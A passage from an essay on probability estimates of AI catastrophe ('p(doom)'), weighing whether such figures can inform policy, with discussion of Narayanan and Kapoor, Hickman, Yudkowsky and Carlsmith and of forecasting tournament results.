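Enough reports could still provide evidence about the effect of news. If a hundred people gave weekly estimates for six months before an event and six months after, much of the variation from mood would cancel out. A lasting change would suggest that the event had influenced them. But it might have done so by prompting them to think harder about arguments they already knew, or by making it respectable to worry. An observer who wants to know how strong the evidence is should examine the event itself and use the change in estimates only as a rough guide.

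### Whether governments should use the figures

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates. Governments owe an explanation to people whose freedom they restrict, such as companies that would have to stop releasing their models openly. They think that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or judgement, and that none of these works for extinction by AI.

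An insurer can estimate a new driver's risk from past accidents, but there are no past cases of a species losing control of its own superintelligent machines. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor substitutes. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction either, but astronomers can estimate how often one occurs from the frequency of smaller impacts and the physics of collisions. There is no comparable theory of the technical progress and politics on which AI risk depends.

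People who forecast by judgement disagree widely about the risk of AI catastrophe. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with excellent records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The forecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of them gave 1 per cent or less.

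Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show who is right, because ordinary forecasts hardly test how well someone judges very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1 per cent. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the other got the better Brier score. The finding that rounding makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate therefore doesn't show that the difference between 3 and 0.38 per cent means much in forecasts of AI catastrophe.

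Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. Even an excellent estimate may be misunderstood by a politician. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave an estimate of 15 per cent and described herself as a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's estimate would be about a thousand times smaller.

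Like Gold's complaint, their argument is about the basis for the figures, so it is largely independent of Harman's. Harman's argument applies just as much to a person's confidence about tomorrow's weather, even though there are plenty of past cases.

In one of several replies, the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. This is unfair as a general charge. They largely accept that one can give a probability to a unique event, and they do not object to forecasting AI risk as research. They deny only that the existing estimates are well enough supported to justify costly restrictions.

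Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy. Hickman works at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. One of Hickman's arguments is that it is much easier to check who predicts AI progress accurately when people give numbers than when they use words such as "serious risk". This is a good reason to ask for numbers on questions that will be settled within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can help governments. But Hickman's argument doesn't answer the harder question of whether success with those forecasts shows skill at predicting extinction.

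A reader commenting below the essay raises a stronger objection, that uncertainty also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know this. They reply in advance, in a note, that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That principle concerns who should have to justify a policy, so someone can accept it and still think the risk is 20 per cent. Harman's objection gives no reason to think it lower, because the limits of human memory don't affect what machines will do.

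Another commenter points out that a government needs to know how much its policy would change the risk, and a single probability doesn't contain that information. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and were certain that engineers would deflect it. The probability of an impact would be close to 0, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection because of that. Similarly, a researcher may say "5 per cent" because they expect governments to act. Williams's figure is more useful because it is conditional on governments doing nothing, but governments would also need to know the probability of catastrophe if they act.

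Rough estimates can be enough for some decisions. Suppose a safety measure would prevent one catastrophe in ten, and a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 1,000 units of whatever people value. With Carlsmith's factors ten points lower, the risk is 1.6 per cent and the measure saves 1.6 units on average. With the factors ten points higher, it saves 12.7. If the measure requires giving up one unit, it is worth taking at either end of the range, and if it requires giving up 20, it is worth taking at neither. The choice of estimate affects the decision only when the sacrifice is between 1.6 and 12.7 units. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that make sense over a range of estimates, although they want policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They also warn that if people treat extinction as an almost infinite loss, nearly any probability will seem to justify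 nearly any measure.

### When to leave the number out

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (July 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, comes closer to Harman than one might expect from a committed Bayesian. He holds that the laws of probability always apply but are often too difficult for people to compute. If P ≠ NP, some updates are probably too difficult even for a superintelligence. His example is a baseball player, who should watch the ball and run rather than calculate a distribution over where it will land. Yudkowsky sums up his position as "Numbers should come from numbers," and generally advises against making up a probability without a decent basis for it.

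Yudkowsky's example is an argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. A conference speaker gave a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 that the physicists' safety papers contained an error, and at least 1 in 1,000 that the collider would destroy the world if they did. Multiplying these gives at least one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might be wrong, but he objected that the numbers made a guess seem authoritative. No further physics paper could have answered the argument, since that paper might be wrong too. He preferred to debate whether to ban every experiment whose safety nobody can prove with certainty.

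Carlsmith's inputs would mostly fail this test, because he got them by judgement. But he gave numbers to expose disagreements that phrases like "significant risk" hide, and he asked readers to replace any they disliked with their own. A critic who puts the fifth premise at 5 per cent instead of 40 can see where they disagree with him and that the change lowers the product from 5.1 to 0.6 per cent. Yudkowsky himself allows that putting numbers on gut feelings can help people notice inconsistencies, which is how Carlsmith discovered that his 5 per cent was too low.

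Yudkowsky reports that he would be more alarmed by a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. Yet he doubts that he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He left this inconsistency unresolved because changing one of the numbers would have made him more consistent without making him more accurate. Lists of p(doom) now include a figure of more than 95 per cent for him.

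One alternative is to describe the risk in words. According to Semafor, Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. This avoids false precision, but one reader may take "meaningful" to mean 2 per cent and another 40 per cent. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available and recommends additional tools for expressing uncertainty that don't require a probability. These tools may suit someone who can say that one danger is greater than another but not by how much.

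Even if people don't store degrees of belief, reporting a probability of AI catastrophe is better than flatly predicting that one will or won't happen. A flat prediction needs support from past cases, a theory or good judgement just as "10 per cent" does, and it leaves out how confident the researcher is. Suppose ten out of a hundred dangers would lead to disaster, and nobody could tell which. Giving each a probability of 0.1 would earn an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Predicting safety every time would score 0.1, and predicting disaster every time would score 0.9.

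On Harman's theory, a person can believe outright that the danger of an AI catastrophe is serious enough to justify precautions, without believing that a catastrophe will happen or that it won't. The theory therefore doesn't recommend making flat predictions.

Anyone who does give a number can make it more useful by stating the event, the period, what they assume governments will do, and how much the figure changes from day to day. Carlsmith's report covers most of this. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind their figures, but many estimates of AI catastrophe have little of either.
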